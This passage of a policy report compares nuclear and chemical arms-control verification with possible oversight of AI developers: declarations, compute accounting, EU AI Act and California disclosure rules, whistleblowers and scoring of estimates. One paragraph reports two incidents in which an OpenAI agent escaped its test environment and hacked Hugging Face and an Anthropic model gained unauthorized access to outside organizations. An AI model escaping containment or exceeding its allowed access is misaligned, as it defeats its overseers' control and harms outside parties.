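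Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked material that governments had declared, so it missed Iraq's secret program. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) explains that in 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Inspectors also began wiping surfaces in and around plants to collect particles, which can reveal whether a plant has enriched uranium further than its operators say.

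Even so, the IAEA often can't confirm that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. In 2024, 137 countries had both a full inspection agreement and the protocol, and the IAEA reached that conclusion for 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use, which doesn't mean it suspected them of hiding more.

### What an incomplete declaration is good for

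Even a false declaration can be useful, because inspectors can look for contradictions in it. North Korea gave the IAEA its first full declaration in May 1992. Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves liquid waste, and the plutonium and waste from the same work should match. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports that they didn't, which suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. The agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold waste, and North Korea refused. In April 1993, the agency's board found the country in breach of its agreement.

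Inspectors could find a mismatch only because North Korea had declared figures for them to check. But the mismatch didn't establish how much plutonium was missing. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the fuel's history, and the agency could never verify the declaration.

Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete too, but the OPCW still used it to confirm the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had listed. Filling the gaps has been much slower, and most of the OPCW's questions were still open in May 2026. Iraq's records also had gaps, but Iraq had no hidden stockpiles. A contradiction in the records gives inspectors a reason to look, but they usually need access to find out what it means.

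The same kind of check could work for AI. Suppose a developer declares that it has 60,000 chips and that in one quarter it used 45 million chip-hours to serve customers, 30 million for experiments and 15 million to train a named model. That adds up to 90 million. Electricity records indicate that the chips were busy 85 percent of the time:

60,000 × 24 × 91 × 0.85 ≈ 111 million chip-hours

About 21 million chip-hours are unaccounted for, more than the declared training run used. The cause could be poor bookkeeping or an undeclared model, but an outsider can now ask the developer about a specific discrepancy.

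### What an AI inspectorate would have to collect

Krawec compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents and discusses three in detail.

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and leaks | High |
| Voluntary reports by governments | Developers' summaries of computing use, safety tests and outside audits | Medium |
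| Itemized list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of chips and other hardware at a data center | Low |

Independent researchers could build the database without anyone's permission. The hardware list would need an international body with the power to demand it, and no such body exists.

Even a perfect hardware list would not remove the main uncertainties. In the worked estimate of a training run at Colossus 2, better hardware figures hardly narrowed the range. Knowing what share of the site the developer used would narrow it more, from a high figure nearly seven times the low one to just under four times. An AI inspectorate would therefore need records of how developers use their chips as well as how many they own. It would also need a list of internal models with their test results, because compute is a poor predictor of what a model can do.

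### What developers must disclose today

The European Union already requires developers to record much of this information, but most of it goes to officials. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of these models, subject to confidentiality, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*.

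Developers must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request (Future of Life Institute's *Article 53*). This documentation includes training compute, training time and energy use, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Developers must publish a summary of the training data (European Commission's *Article 53*).

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a voluntary code that gives developers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign it, but developers that do sign commit to giving the AI Office a full risk report by the time they release a model, and to reporting serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

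California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, as enacted, takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

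| Information | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model exceeds the EU threshold | European Commission | A list of such models |
| Training compute, time and energy (EU) | AI Office, on request | No required disclosure |
| Training data (EU) | AI Office, on request | A summary |
| Full risk report (EU code) | AI Office | A summary, where safety requires it |
| Serious incidents (EU code) | AI Office and national authorities | No required disclosure |
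| Safety framework and release reports (California) | The public | Published versions, with redactions |
| Risks from models used internally (California) | State emergency office | No required disclosure |

European officials can request the training compute figures that outsiders are trying to estimate. The AI Office could publish each model's figure after two or three years, much as the United States declassified the sizes of its past stockpiles. By then the figure would be less useful to competitors, and outsiders would have official figures to check their estimates against.

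Unreleased models are a bigger gap. OpenAI's model was not on the market when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the company wouldn't yet have owed a full report on it under the EU code. The code does give officials some advance warning. Each risk report must describe how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ. Developers must also estimate when they will reach the next level of risk, which they may give as a range of dates or as probabilities. If the AI Office compared these estimates with what happened, it could learn which developers forecast their own progress well.

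### Does access work?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

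Two incidents that summer have become an early test of these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

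The power to demand documents has already been useful, but it is too early to know what the documents will reveal. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research. If they are right, European officials could not use this power to examine the testing of unreleased models, which are the models outsiders know least about.

Evaluators who have access to a model may still not discover what it can do. Even OpenAI didn't know that its model could solve a prize problem until it tried, and evaluators with a small budget could miss more. Under the EU code, developers should therefore consider the computing power available to a model in use, and give the AI Office random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test. Industry objected that an earlier draft went far beyond current practice by giving outside evaluators ample time, computing and nearly unrestricted access.

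### Protecting insiders

Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons program and the Novichok nerve agents, but the chemist who disclosed Novichok was arrested, and fear of the same might keep others quiet.

The effect of legal protection for whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose 200 employees know about a hidden model, and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 63 percent. If protection doubles each person's chance to 1 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 87 percent. If only 20 people know, the same protection raises it from 10 percent to 18 percent. Such small groups may become more common as AI agents take over more of the research.

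The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU code had recommended one because they thought existing legal protection was too limited. The code itself mentions not retaliating against people who tell authorities about serious risks, but only as one example of a healthy company culture. California protects employees who work on safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities.

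These protections cover reports of danger. An OpenAI employee who wanted to reveal the Navier–Stokes proof on September 6 would probably have had no protection, because a proof about fluids isn't dangerous. Reports that qualify go to officials, who may keep them confidential. Whistleblower laws may therefore improve governments' knowledge much more than public estimates.

### The objections

Meta said it refused to sign the EU code because taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Developers also worry about revealing trade secrets. The usual solution is to give officials the full report and the public a summary with the sensitive parts removed. This protects secrets from competitors but leaves outside analysts with little to check.

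Security is harder to reconcile with disclosure, because an office that held every leading developer's chip inventory, security plans and test results would be an attractive target for foreign spies. A sensible compromise would be for the office to collect totals routinely and send inspectors to examine the most sensitive records on the developer's premises.

The cost to governments is modest. The code's chairs recommended about 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for enforcing the whole Act. Large developers can also afford to comply, and may be able to reuse much of the work across jurisdictions. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, drew on both the EU code and California's law in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

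Smaller companies have more reason to complain that such rules favor incumbents. A reporting cost of $2 million a year would be 0.01 percent of a $20 billion budget but 4 percent of a $50 million one. The EU code allows simplified compliance for small companies, and its chairs assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 developers. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Training Meta's Llama 3 405B had already taken almost four times that much compute. The complaint will get stronger unless the EU raises the threshold as the leading models grow.

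### A format for published estimates

Analysts can improve their own work without a new law. A brief warning about overconfidence slightly improved officials' judgments in Friedman's study, and scoring their own estimates should help analysts more, because it shows them their errors. But an estimate can be scored only if its author states it precisely. Here is a format for doing that, filled in with Epoch AI's figures for the power of Colossus 2.

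| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Colossus 2 had about 900 megawatts of IT power in September 2026 |
| Range and probability | 80 percent chance of 640 to 1,260 megawatts; 34 percent chance of at least 1,000 |
| Origin of each input | 946 megawatts from server power, based partly on SpaceX's filing; 850 from cooling equipment; 900 from gas turbines |
| Independence | The cooling and turbine checks use evidence from outside the building, but Epoch made all three calculations |
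| What would change the answer | A utility record of the site's demand, or proof that Epoch misidentified the cooling units |
| Date for scoring | December 31, 2027, against a company filing or utility record for September 2026 |

The central figure is the average of the three inputs. Although the inputs are within about 11 percent of one another, the table keeps Epoch's usual, wider margin of a factor of 1.4 either way, because one organization's calculations can all contain the same mistake. The 34 percent figure assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

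If a filing later gives 1,100 megawatts, the range contains the true figure, but the claim about 1,000 megawatts gets a poor Brier score of (1 − 0.34)², or 0.44. If the filing gives 800, the range also contains the true figure, and the score is 0.12. One result isn't enough to judge an analyst, but after 50 such estimates, about 40 of the ranges should have contained the true figure.

This format would have exposed weaknesses in some earlier estimates. The IISS would have had to list "Iraq's designers have finished their work" as an assumption and state how likely Iraq was to obtain fissile material. Karber would have had to give a source for his figure of 2,350 Chinese warheads. Politicians could still have quoted the headline claim and left out the rest, so any condition should be part of the claim itself.

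If no usable figure for Colossus 2 appears by the end of 2027, the analyst should mark the estimate "unscored" and keep it on the list. Otherwise readers can't tell what share of the analyst's estimates has been checked.
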